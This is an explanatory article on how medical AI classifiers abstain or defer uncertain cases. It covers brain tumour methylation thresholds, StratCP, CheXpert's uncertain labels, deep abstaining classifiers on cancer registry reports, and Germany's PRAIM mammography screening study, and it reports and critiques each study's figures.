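*Methylation Profiling in Diffuse Gliomas* argues against any hard cutoff, because a cutoff implies that a score just below it is worthless. The Heidelberg team uses a sliding scale instead. It generally accepts a score of 0.84 if nothing else contradicts the result, and discards scores below 0.5. It treats scores in between as leads. For example, a score of 0.75 for pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma would prompt a test of the BRAF gene, which is mutated in about 70% of those tumours. If the sample contains little tumour, the team accepts a lower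 score, and if it contains almost none, the team discusses another biopsy. This is much more useful than reporting only "no match", because each result has its own next step.

The meaning of "no match" also varies between publications. Capper and colleagues use it for scores below 0.9, while Drexler and colleagues use it for scores below 0.3. *SNUH methylation classifier for CNS tumors* has separate categories for "likely match" and "uncertain", and uses "no match" for a result that turned out to be incorrect. Cutoffs don't transfer between technologies either. In *Rapid DNA methylation-based classification of pediatric brain tumors from ultrasonic aspirate specimens*, a neural network trained on the same references but using DNA data from a different device needed a cutoff of 0.2. Fifteen of 19 tumours passed this cutoff, and the network diagnosed all 15 correctly.

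### StratCP: choosing the error rate first

StratCP, a method from a Harvard group, lets a hospital choose a tolerable error rate and then finds the patients whose predictions the hospital can act on. With a fixed cutoff, the hospital chooses a score first and only then learns the error rate. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) explains how StratCP processes an existing model's output without retraining the model. The team tested it with RETFound, a model for retinal images, and UNI, a model for tissue slides stained the usual pink and purple. For brain tumours, the goal is to find patients whose diagnosis is clear from the slide, so that only the rest need molecular tests.

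StratCP's "action arm" limits the false discovery rate, which is selective risk averaged over repeated use. The calculation requires past patients with confirmed diagnoses. Suppose a hospital has 999 such patients and 200 new ones, and will tolerate 5% of its actions being wrong.

- At a confidence cutoff of 0.80, 29 past patients had a wrong prediction above the cutoff. Adding one, as in any conformal p-value, gives 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%, which corresponds to 6 of the 200 new patients. If 100 new patients are above the cutoff, about 6% of the actions would be wrong, which is too many.
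- At 0.85, only 19 past patients had a wrong prediction above the cutoff. That gives 2%, or 4 new patients. If 90 new patients are above this cutoff, about 4.4% of the actions would be wrong, so the hospital can act on those 90.

The other 110 patients enter the "deferral arm", where each gets a set of candidate diagnoses. Ordinary conformal prediction would calibrate these sets on all past patients, which would overstate their reliability because the deferred patients are harder to diagnose. For example, suppose the sets contain the correct diagnosis 99% of the time for the 60% of patients who are easy, and 89% of the time for the other 40%. The overall rate is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 89% = 95%, which meets a 95% target. But the hospital acts on the easy patients and needs the sets only for the others, whose sets miss the correct diagnosis 11% of the time instead of 5%. StratCP therefore applies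 its selection rule to the past patients too, and calibrates the sets only on those it would have deferred.

If two diagnoses have similar probabilities, StratCP has an optional step that prefers the one clinically closer to those already in the set, such as a neighbouring stage of retinopathy or a tumour of the same grade. This makes the sets more useful to a doctor, because related diagnoses are more likely than unrelated ones to call for the same follow-up test. StratCP calibrates the list after reordering it, so the guarantee still holds.

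| Task | StratCP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 39 eye conditions, at most 5% wrong | 119.2 patients selected, 4.8% wrong | Standard conformal prediction: 97.5 selected, 4.0% wrong |
| Detecting IDH mutations in tumours, at most 5% wrong | 4.6% wrong | Standard conformal prediction: 9.6% wrong |
| Predicting survival of at least 18 months with glioma, at least 95% right | 36.6 patients selected, 95.4% right | Standard conformal prediction: 2.1 selected; most likely answer: 77.7% right |

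IDH is a gene whose mutations separate the main kinds of adult glioma. Moon and Jin explain in a poster that the standard method acted whenever a patient's set contained a single diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues had warned against that practice, and the IDH result supports their warning: the share of errors was nearly twice the permitted level.

In the eye result, StratCP selected about 22 more patients than the standard method and made roughly two more mistakes, an error rate of about 8% among the extra patients. This is compatible with the 5% limit because the limit, like other conformal guarantees, holds only on average, so very safe cases can offset riskier ones.

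Moon and Jin estimate that diagnosing a glioblastoma from the slide alone saves about 8.7 days of laboratory time and $1,650 per patient. Their national estimate of $12.5 million a year implies about 7,600 such patients annually in the United States. Besides permitting some errors, skipping the methylation test loses information about the tumour's prognosis and possible drug targets. A related paper, also called *Act or Defer*, applies StratCP to health records, for tasks such as predicting pancreatic cancer and the length of a hospital stay.

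### What the guarantee needs

Like other conformal methods, StratCP needs confirmed local cases that resemble the new patients, so a hospital that starts receiving more difficult referrals can exceed its error limit without noticing. StratCP also doesn't limit how many patients it defers. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* describes the same limitation in a similar method, which limits errors among accepted predictions but doesn't guarantee how many it accepts. With a weak model and a strict error limit, nearly every patient could be deferred.

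Rare diseases make strict error limits hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 5%, a hospital needs at least 59 accepted cases without a mistake, and for a limit of 1% it needs 299. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) reports this problem in medical imaging. Its method could certify a 5% limit on severe errors for COVID-19 and skin-lesion images, but it could not certify a 1% limit in any of three settings, because that would have required more severe cases than were available, even with no errors. Fourteen of the brain tumour subclasses in the database of Sill and colleagues have at most 50 known cases each, too few to verify even a 5% limit for any one of them separately.

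The candidate sets can't include the correct diagnosis for a deferred patient whose tumour isn't on the model's list. The sets can still meet the 95% target on average if such patients make up less than 5% of the deferred group, but not if they make up more. Such patients are probably more common in the deferred group than among patients in general, since unusual tumours tend to get low scores. A pathologist would need a separate "none of these" result to know to look beyond the list.

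## Training a classifier to output Unknown

The brain tumour classifier did not learn to recognise "no match" cases, because its developers added the cutoff after training. Developers can instead include the Unknown label in training, so that the network learns which cases to defer. The training signal can come from cases that doctors marked as uncertain, a penalty for abstaining, or real examples of conditions outside the classifier's list. All of these take more work than setting a confidence threshold on an ordinary classifier, and often bring little benefit.

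### Radiologists' hedges as training labels

Radiologists often hedge in their reports ("possible pneumonia"), and those phrases seem to offer ready-made training data for an Unknown label. For *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) collected 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford. They wrote a program that uses the summary of each report to mark 14 observations as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) was marked uncertain in 12.8% of the X-ray studies and positive in only 6.8%. For pneumonia, uncertain labels outnumbered positive ones by more than three to one.

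The team then trained the same network under five policies:

- Ignore: leave uncertain labels out of the loss.
- Negative: count them as "no".
- Positive: count them as "yes".
- Self-training: train a network that ignores them, replace each uncertain label with that network's predicted probability, and train again.
- Own class: have the network output a probability for "uncertain" alongside "yes" and "no".

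Three radiologists read the X-rays of the 200 patients in the comparison. Each score below is the probability that the network ranks a patient with the finding above one without it.

| Finding | Ignore | Negative | Positive | Self-training | Own class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
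| Consolidation | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

Treating uncertain labels as positive worked best for atelectasis and oedema, while treating them as their own class worked best for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion. Self-training was best for consolidation, but only barely. The difference between the best and worst methods was statistically significant only for atelectasis and cardiomegaly, so most of this ranking could be due to chance.

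The atelectasis result makes sense because radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually think it is there. They also often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the program marks as uncertain for both findings. A panel of radiologists who reviewed such cases often decided that the patient had atelectasis and not consolidation. Counting uncertain labels as positive therefore helps with atelectasis but hurts with consolidation.

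For cardiomegaly, some uncertain labels came from "minimal cardiac enlargement", which describes a borderline heart. Others came from "stable cardiac contours", which fits a normal heart or an enlarged one that hasn't changed. A radiologist who wrote the second phrase may have had no doubt about the heart's size and just not mentioned it.

A hedge such as "possible" in a radiology report records what the radiologist could conclude about the patient. A network's reliability on the same image also depends on its training data. A network trained on tens of thousands of effusions may be reliable on an image where a cautious radiologist wrote "possible", but it may be badly wrong on a clear X-ray of a child if it was trained only on adults. Training on hedges teaches the network to predict where Stanford's radiologists hedge, which doesn't teach it to output Unknown for images unlike its training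 data.

CheXpert's networks also never output Unknown. Even the network that treated "uncertain" as its own class dropped that probability at test time and rescaled the other two. If it computed 20% "yes", 30% "no" and 50% "uncertain", it output 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 40% "yes". Abstaining couldn't have improved a network's test score, because every case had a definite answer. The radiologists who labeled the test cases could choose "uncertain likely" or "uncertain unlikely", but the team converted these to positive and negative.

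### Grading the hedges

A single "uncertain" label does not distinguish "probable" from "cannot determine". Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, grade such phrases on five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and not asserted, meaning the writer only wants to check for the condition. Their benchmark contains 9,184 graded phrases from 1,200 hospital documents. The distinctions can be very fine. For example, "concerning for" counts as probable, but "concern for" counts as not asserted.

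With grades like these, a developer could treat "probable" as mostly positive and keep the Unknown label for "indeterminate", which would leave far fewer Unknown examples. Of the phrases, 467 are indeterminate, 2,147 are probable and 2,631 are possible. The proportions in everyday reports may differ because the sample favoured documents with many levels.

Software can't yet be trusted to assign the grades unchecked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025, chose the right level for 78.4% of a sample of 500 phrases. It did well on "certainly absent" (an F1 score of 0.95) and worst on "possible" (0.67). Some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark, whose labels came from hand-written rules. Human reviewers judged only 82% of a sample of those labels to be correct.

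Language models also tend to delete hedges. Du and colleagues had three 2025 models summarise the documents for clinicians or rewrite them for patients. The models preserved the original level of certainty for only 34–46% of the conditions they kept, and turned about two in five into definite statements. Instructing the models to preserve uncertainty raised the best result to 62.5%. Newer models may do better, but anyone who builds training labels from machine-written summaries should check that the summaries kept the hedges.

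### An extra class with a price

A network can also learn to abstain without any training cases marked Unknown. *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) introduced the deep abstaining classifier, which has one extra output for the probability of abstaining. It learns from its errors during training when to abstain.

An ordinary network's loss on a training case is −ln *r*, where *r* is the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. This is 0.11 when *r* is 90% and 2.30 when *r* is 10%. The abstaining classifier's loss is

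loss = (1 − *q*) × (−ln *r*) + α × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *q*))

Here *q* is the probability of abstaining, and *r* is the correct diagnosis's share of the remaining probability. Raising *q* shrinks the first term, the ordinary loss, but increases the second, a penalty for abstaining whose size depends on α.

For a given *r*, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives the *q* that minimizes it. This *q* is zero if −ln *r* is at most α, and 1 − α ÷ (−ln *r*) otherwise. Suppose the classifier reads pathology reports to work out where a cancer began. It gives the correct organ a probability of 90% on an easy report, but 10% on a confusing one about a breast cancer that has spread to the lung.

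| Price α | Best *q*, easy report | Best *q*, confusing report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.98 | Abstains on both |
| 1 | 0 | 0.57 | Abstains on the confusing report only |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Answers both |

With a penalty of 1 for abstaining, abstaining lowers the loss on the confusing report from 2.30 to 1.83. If the penalty is close to zero, the classifier can abstain on every case at almost no loss and learns nothing. If the penalty is very high, the system becomes an ordinary classifier. The penalty is the same no matter who receives the case next, unlike in methods that train against a clinician's accuracy.

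The correct diagnosis is known only in training, so for a new patient the network has to recognise from the input alone the kind of case it used to get wrong. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested this ability on everyday photographs. They gave random labels to 10% of the training images and put a smudge on each of those. The trained network abstained on most of the smudged test images and on few others.

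In a harder version, the researchers randomised the label of every monkey in the training set. The network then abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set. An ordinary network gave many of the monkeys a label with at least 90% confidence, and most of those labels were wrong, so a confidence threshold would have accepted them. A medical equivalent might be a disease that one group of doctors consistently mislabelled.

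The penalty for deferring is hard to set. If it stays fixed, the deferral rate eventually drifts to either zero or 100%. It falls to zero because a large network can memorise even random labels, and deferring on a memorised case no longer reduces the loss. Thulasidasan and colleagues therefore trained without abstention for 20 passes through the data, then introduced a low penalty and raised it gradually. Even then, the network in the smudge experiment began to memorise after about 160 passes, so they chose the version that did best on a separate validation set.

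### Abstaining on cancer-registry reports

American cancer registries code the details of each new tumour from pathology reports, which takes trained staff a lot of time. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, applied the deep abstaining classifier to about 320,000 such reports. The classifier coded six fields, each with its own abstention class. The team trained the network on reports from Louisiana and Kentucky, then tested it on other reports from those states and on reports from Utah and New Jersey.

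| Field | Accuracy of an ordinary classifier on all reports (Louisiana–Kentucky) | Coverage and accuracy with abstention (Louisiana–Kentucky) | Coverage and accuracy with abstention (Utah–New Jersey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (such as benign or malignant) | 97.9% | 100%, 97.9% | 100%, 96.6% |
| Site (organ) | 92.0% | 75.5%, 98.8% | 71.1%, 98.1% |
| Laterality (side of the body) | 91.3% | 56.1%, 98.5% | 51.8%, 97.4% |
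| Histology (tumour type) | 77.6% | 61.3%, 90.3% | 52.6%, 87.9% |
| Grade | 76.7% | 75.9%, 83.4% | 70.3%, 78.2% |
| Subsite (part of the organ) | 65.1% | 79.6%, 73.7% | 78.3%, 71.4% |

Abstention worked best for the site, where it cut the error rate from 8.0% to 1.2%. For the subsite, the error rate fell only from 34.9% to 26.3%, which is still far too high to use the predictions without checking them.

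The special training didn't make the answers more accurate. On the reports whose site the abstaining classifier coded, it was right 98.80% of the time, and an ordinary network of the same design was right 98.75% of the time. All the gain came from choosing which reports to skip, and that choice was fairly crude. The published figures imply that the ordinary network would have coded the site correctly on about 71% of the skipped reports, and the laterality on about 82%. Some of those correct answers would have been lucky guesses, but the abstaining classifier probably also skipped many reports unnecessarily.

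To see what triggered the label, Dhaubhadel and colleagues used LIME, a technique that estimates how much each word influenced the output. Words about metastasis, the spread of a cancer, were an important trigger. The stem "metast" appeared in 65% of the skipped lung cancer reports they examined and 40% of the correctly coded ones. Skipping such reports is reasonable because the registries code the organ where the cancer began, and a report on a metastasis may discuss several organs. But the skipped reports often did contain relevant information, and 64% of the skipped breast cancer reports included the word "breast".

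Some reports don't contain the answer. *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* (Peluso, Danciu and colleagues, 2024) explains that registry staff code the tumour, not the individual report, so a report may carry a code that nobody could work out from its text. The evidence in such a report is insufficient, and a program could look up the tumour's other reports before asking a person. In a report that discusses three organs, the evidence is more likely to be ambiguous. The deep abstaining classifier has only one abstention output per field, so it can't send the two kinds of report to different places.

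On reports from Utah and New Jersey, the classifier abstained more often for five of the six fields, which is the right response to less familiar data, but its accuracy still fell. For the behaviour field, it never abstained in either pair of states, although its error rate rose from 2.2% to 3.4%.

### Rare skin conditions as outlier classes

Neither hedging nor a penalty exposes a network to cases outside its list of diagnoses. Dermatology can supply such cases, because many skin conditions are each too rare to train a reliable class. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2022), Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google trained a classifier on 26 common conditions plus photographs of many rare ones. They used the rare ones to teach the network to recognize conditions that were not on its list, rather than to diagnose each one.

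Roy and colleagues gave each rare condition its own outlier class and added up the probabilities of those classes. A single "other" class would be simpler, but rare conditions can have little in common, and a network that has to treat a rare tumour and a rare rash as one thing may learn a poor description of both. Suppose a photograph gets 30% for eczema and 25%, 25% and 20% for three rare conditions. Eczema has the highest single probability, but the outlier classes total 70%, so the right output is Unknown. The Heidelberg classifier similarly adds up scores within tumour families, but it does so to reach a diagnosis.

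The loss has one part for choosing the correct individual class and another for assigning the right total probability to the rare conditions as a group. Mistaking one rare condition for another therefore raises only the first part, while mistaking a rare condition for eczema raises both.

The important test used rare conditions that the network had not seen in training. Several outlier classes separated these from the common conditions better than a single catch-all class did. This result is encouraging because clinics will often see rare conditions that the developers had no pictures of. The method still relies on a new condition looking more like the rare training examples than the common ones. There is also no particular reason to expect it to work on other unfamiliar input, such as a picture from a new type of camera.

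An unlisted condition is harder to flag with an ordinary classifier and a threshold because, like the Heidelberg classifier, such a system can flag it only if it happens to spread its probability across the listed conditions.

### Thresholding one finding at a time

A chest X-ray can show several findings, and a network may predict one with high confidence and another with low confidence. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a November study in *Scientific Reports* of a system that withholds individual findings instead of whole images. The system uses DenseNet-121, the same network design as CheXpert, and is not trained to abstain. For each finding, the system computes the entropy of the network's probability, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, a radiologist judges that finding.

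With only two possible answers, an entropy threshold is a symmetric band around 50%. For example, a threshold of 0.72 bits withholds every probability between 20% and 80%. Like the sepsis band of 25–75%, this treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. A threshold shared by all findings will also almost never withhold a rare finding if the network rarely gives it a probability above 10%. The researchers also tried a separate threshold for each finding, set to withhold a chosen share of cases. At 70% coverage, this would withhold the rare finding in the 30% of images with the highest entropy, even if that means withholding every probability above 4%.

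On a large public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), deferring 30% of decisions (70% coverage) raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 0.07 to 0.09 for the four findings studied. Balanced error fell by 25–36%. These ranges suggest that balanced error was around a quarter at full coverage and still close to a fifth at 70% coverage. Yesil reports that the gains held when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another.

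Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels. Irvin and colleagues warned in 2019 that the NIH test labels came from a program that reads reports, not from radiologists looking at the images. On a separate set of reports, that program was much worse than their own labelling program at recognising uncertain wording.

If a classifier withholds 30% of findings, radiologists may still have to read more than 30% of the images. With four findings per image and independent abstentions, only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the images would get all four answers. If the abstentions always fell on the same images, 70% would. The registry results suggest partial overlap. The classifier gave a site for 75.5% of reports and a laterality for 56.1%, and it gave both, along with a behaviour code, for 49.2%. Independence would have produced about 42%, and complete overlap 56%. A radiologist who opens an image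 to judge one finding will see the other three anyway, so the time saved depends mostly on how many images need no human reading.

### Whether special training beats a threshold

The best direct comparison in medicine comes from the cancer registries. Peluso and colleagues, who included two developers of the deep abstaining classifier, compared that classifier with four ways of computing confidence from an ordinary network. The simplest uses the highest class probability, and the second uses the gap between the two highest. If a network gives one report 50% for lung and 45% for breast, and another 50% for lung and no more than 5% for any other class, the highest probability is the same for both, but the gap is 5 points for the first and at least 45 for the second. The third method divides the highest probability by the entropy across all classes, and the fourth uses past results to estimate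 how often predictions with a given score are correct.

The target was 97% accuracy, about what human registry staff achieve. For subsite coding on 371,820 recent reports, the best threshold accepted 138,949 and the deep abstaining classifier accepted 134,152, both at 98% accuracy. The difference in coverage is 1.3 percentage points, but Peluso and colleagues note that the registries' software handles more than 3 million reports a year, so it would amount to nearly 40,000 reports. The reports accepted by the threshold also covered 132 of the 312 subsites, compared with 108 for the deep abstaining classifier, which accepted a higher concentration of reports from common subsites. The best threshold also did better on reports from California and New Mexico, which had supplied no training data.

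Thresholding's 1.3-point lead is small, and picking the best of four methods after seeing the results gave it a slight advantage. Thresholding would still be preferable if the two approaches performed equally, because a registry that wants 95% accuracy instead of 97% can change a threshold in minutes, while the abstaining classifier needs retraining for each new target.

The loss formula also predicts a near-tie. If a network's probabilities match the true frequencies, its average value of −ln *r* on a given kind of case is the entropy of that case. The loss is then lowest when the probability of abstaining is 1 − α ÷ entropy, or zero if the entropy is below α. Such a network withholds its answer on high-entropy cases, as an ordinary classifier with an entropy threshold does. The special training can therefore help only to the extent that the ordinary network's probabilities are wrong.

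In the photograph experiment with smudges, the abstaining classifier had almost the same risk–coverage curve as an ordinary network with a threshold. In the one with monkeys, where the ordinary network was confidently wrong, the abstaining classifier did slightly but consistently better.

Thulasidasan and colleagues got better results by using the abstaining classifier to clean the training data. They randomised 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and removed the images that the classifier still couldn't learn. This discarded 41% of the data and left only about 3% of the remaining labels wrong. Training an ordinary network on the cleaned data raised its accuracy from 85.4% to 90.7%. A hospital with unreliable labels could clean its data in the same way, then use a threshold to decide when to output Unknown. It would need a set of cases with trustworthy labels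 to check against, and it would have to examine the cases it removed. Cleaning the monkey data would have removed nearly every monkey, and cleaning a hospital's data could also remove a rare disease if its labels were inconsistent.

*DEGRE* describes a compromise that keeps an ensemble (several networks trained for the same task) and adds a small network trained to distinguish the ensemble's right answers from its wrong ones. The small network's inputs are the ensemble's average confidence and how much its members disagree. Across twelve sets of medical images, this method reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve (the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage) by an average of 68.2% compared with a fixed threshold on the ensemble's mean prediction. This is a much larger gain than any in the registry studies. But an average of percentage reductions can make a method look better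 than it is, because a drop from 0.1% to 0.03% counts as much as a drop from 10% to 3%.

Thresholds can also make a classifier's results worse. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested uncertainty-based deferral on intensive care patients who could have several conditions at once. Deferring the uncertain predictions often made the results on the remaining ones substantially worse, even for models with strong overall scores. The models tended to be uncertain about correct predictions and confident in wrong ones, especially for conditions with few training examples.

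Deferral could make a classifier less sensitive to a rare condition. Suppose 100 patients have the condition, and the classifier gives 40 of them a probability of 60% and the other 60 a probability of 5%. With a cut-off at 50%, it detects 40 of the 100. If it instead defers every case between 20% and 80%, all 40 correct detections go to a doctor and the 60 misses remain, so its sensitivity among the patients it still classifies is zero. Overall accuracy would hardly change, because nearly all patients lack the condition and still get a correct "no". A hospital should therefore check the risk–coverage curve for each condition separately before it turns on either kind of abstention.

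## German breast screening and the scans left without a label

About six in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in Germany turn out to have it. Because cancer is so rare in this group, a deferral band centred on 50% would work poorly, as it does for sepsis. Vara, a company in Berlin, sells screening software that sets the two edges of the band separately. The software labels a scan normal if its suspicion score is very low, warns the radiologist if the score is very high, and leaves scans in between unlabelled. The developers call this approach "decision referral".

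### Two thresholds on one score

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested deferral on past scans. A neural network gives each woman's set of four mammograms a score from 0 to 1. Scans that score below a lower threshold count as normal, and those above an upper one count as suspicious. The rest go to a radiologist, who doesn't see the score.

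Chow's rule requires a numerical penalty for each kind of mistake, but the team set the thresholds by the share of cases that would fall on the wrong side. In the main version, 97% of cancers in the tuning data scored above the lower threshold, so the software would label the other 3% normal. 98% of healthy women's scans scored below the upper threshold, so the other 2% would wrongly count as suspicious. Unlike learned deferral, this method doesn't take into account which scans radiologists read well.

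The simulation used the software's answer for the scans it classified confidently and the original radiologist's recorded decision for the others. The table shows results from two screening sites that supplied no training data. Their 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans were weighted to match the mix in real screening.

| Cancers above the lower threshold | Healthy scans below the upper threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans correctly labelled normal |
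|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, no AI | | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| 95% | 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| 97% | 99% | 88.4% | 95.0% | 63.0% |
| 97% (main version) | 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| 97% | 95% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 63.0% |
| 99% | 99% | 89.6% | 94.0% | 44.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

Reducing the lower threshold makes the "normal" label safer but leaves more scans for the radiologist. With the upper threshold at 99%, keeping 99% of cancers out of the normal group instead of 97% raises sensitivity by 1.2 points but cuts the share of scans the software clears from 63.0% to 44.5%. Reducing the upper threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and it doesn't change how many scans the software clears.

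The main version beat the average radiologist on both sensitivity and specificity. When the same software classified every scan, it did worse than the radiologist on both, with 84.6% sensitivity and 91.3% specificity. The combination works because the software is more accurate than radiologists on the scans it is confident about, and its less reliable answers fall mostly in the middle band, where the simulation doesn't use them.

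These sensitivities are relative to the cancers that radiologists found at screening, so 87.2% is the share of those cancers that one of the two original readers caught. Cancers that both readers missed aren't in the data, so the simulation can't show whether the software would have found them. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident label and would read the remaining scans exactly as they had before. Only a study with working radiologists could test these assumptions.

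### What the radiologists saw

PRAIM was that kind of study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. From July 2021 to February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites screened 463,094 women aged 50 to 69. In the German programme, two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, where they decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

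Radiologists could submit each report from Vara's viewer or from their usual software. A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. After exclusions for missing data and cancellations, that group had 260,739 women and the control group 201,079. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one reader used the viewer and the other worked without AI.

| Software's assessment | Share of the AI group | What a radiologist using the viewer saw | Median reading time |
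|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal | 59.4% | A "normal" tag in the worklist, before opening the scan | 16 seconds |
| Uncertain | 39.1% | Nothing | 30 seconds |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | Nothing at first, then a warning if the radiologist called the scan unsuspicious | 99 seconds |

The warning, called the safety net, appears only after the radiologist has judged a highly suspicious scan to be clear. The viewer then marks the region that triggered the warning and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist can accept or reject the suggestion.

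A blank entry works as an Unknown label, with a deferral rate of 39.1%. But radiologists still read all the scans, including those tagged normal, so the tags could save time only by making readings shorter. It is unclear whether they did, because the team couldn't measure reading times in the control group, and scans that the software tags normal are probably quicker to read even without the tag.

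### Cancers found through the prompt and under a "normal" tag

In the AI group, 3,959 scans exceeded the safety net's threshold. Radiologists had called 2,233 of them unsuspicious and so saw the warning. They accepted it for 1,077 scans. After the consensus conferences, 541 of the women were recalled, and 204 had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 warnings shown, a good yield for a disease that affects six women in 1,000.

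Eisemann and colleagues state that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is true only if the second reader also judged those scans normal, and the published counts don't show whether this happened. The radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal, or one in about 7,700. In the control group, the software rated 107,164 scans normal without showing its tag to the radiologists who submitted the reports, and they found 25 cancers among these, or one in about 4,300. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had 36 such cancers instead of 20. The tag may therefore have led radiologists to overlook about 16 cancers. The numbers are small, and the two groups had different mixes of radiologists, so this is only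 weak evidence of a problem. Neither count includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

The team also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%, and the estimated detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's. In the AI group, this policy would have missed the 20 cancers and spared 1,905 women a recall, or about 95 recalls avoided for each cancer missed. The unknown number of missed cancers matters much more when no human looks at the scan, though the policy is tempting for a programme short of radiologists.

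### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), without raising the recall rate. These adjusted figures are quite different from the raw ones.

| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
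| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists read the normal-tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because consensus conferences were easier when everyone had annotated the scans in the same software, and because Vara's viewer couldn't zoom all four images together for part of the study. This switching moved women with cancer into the control group. Scans without a "normal" tag contained nearly all the cancers, and they made up 40.6% of the AI group and 46.7% of the control group. If the AI had had no effect, cancer detection would have appeared about 13% lower in the AI group.

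The team learned of the habit during data collection and changed its analysis plan. For each scan, the new method estimates the probability that a radiologist would read it in the AI viewer, given who was reading it and whether it was tagged "normal". It then weights the scan by the probability of the opposite choice. Suppose one pair of radiologists uses the viewer for 90 of 100 normal-tagged scans. Those 90 scans get a weight of 0.1 each and the other 10 get 0.9 each, so each group's weights add up to 9. A pair that splits 100 scans evenly contributes 25 to each group, and a pair that always uses the viewer contributes nothing. The result therefore mostly describes radiologists who used both kinds of software.

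The increase in detection is fairly robust. It is 8% in the raw counts, about 23% after correcting for the "normal" tag alone (which can be calculated from the published counts), and 17.6% after also correcting for reader pairs. The safety net's 204 cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, would explain most of the adjusted difference of 1.0 per 1,000.

The recall result is more fragile. The raw recall rate was 16% higher with AI, and correcting for the tag alone widens the gap, so the reversal must come from the correction for reader pairs. That correction could well be right, since radiologists who recall many women may also have been keener on the new viewer. But the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends heavily on it.

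Some imbalance between the groups may also remain. The adjustment separates scans tagged normal from all others, but not uncertain scans from highly suspicious ones. Among scans without the tag, 3.7% were highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may have had slightly more cancer to find. Also adjusting for age, breast density and screening round left the 17.6% unchanged. A check with a placebo in place of the AI found a difference of 0.8%, close to the expected zero, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several points is possible. Vara funded the study and helped design and write it.

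Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread into surrounding tissue and might never have caused harm. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Is saying nothing neutral?

Leibig and colleagues withheld Vara's score on referred scans so as not to bias the reader, and there is good evidence that such a bias exists. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read 758 Swedish mammograms without AI and again, at least six weeks later, with another company's AI score on every scan. Of the scans they had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion without AI, the first reader switched 30% to "negative" and the second reader switched 48%. Neither switched more than 10% of the scans they had rated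 4 or 5. About a third of all the switches to "negative" were on scans of women who had cancer.

Radiologists thus followed the AI most when they were least sure. If the AI's confidence is also low on that scan, hiding its prediction removes a source of error and loses little useful information. The safety net also limits undue reliance, because its warning comes after the radiologist has decided and can only add suspicion. The "normal" tag has neither protection, since radiologists see it before they open the scan and it can lower their suspicion.

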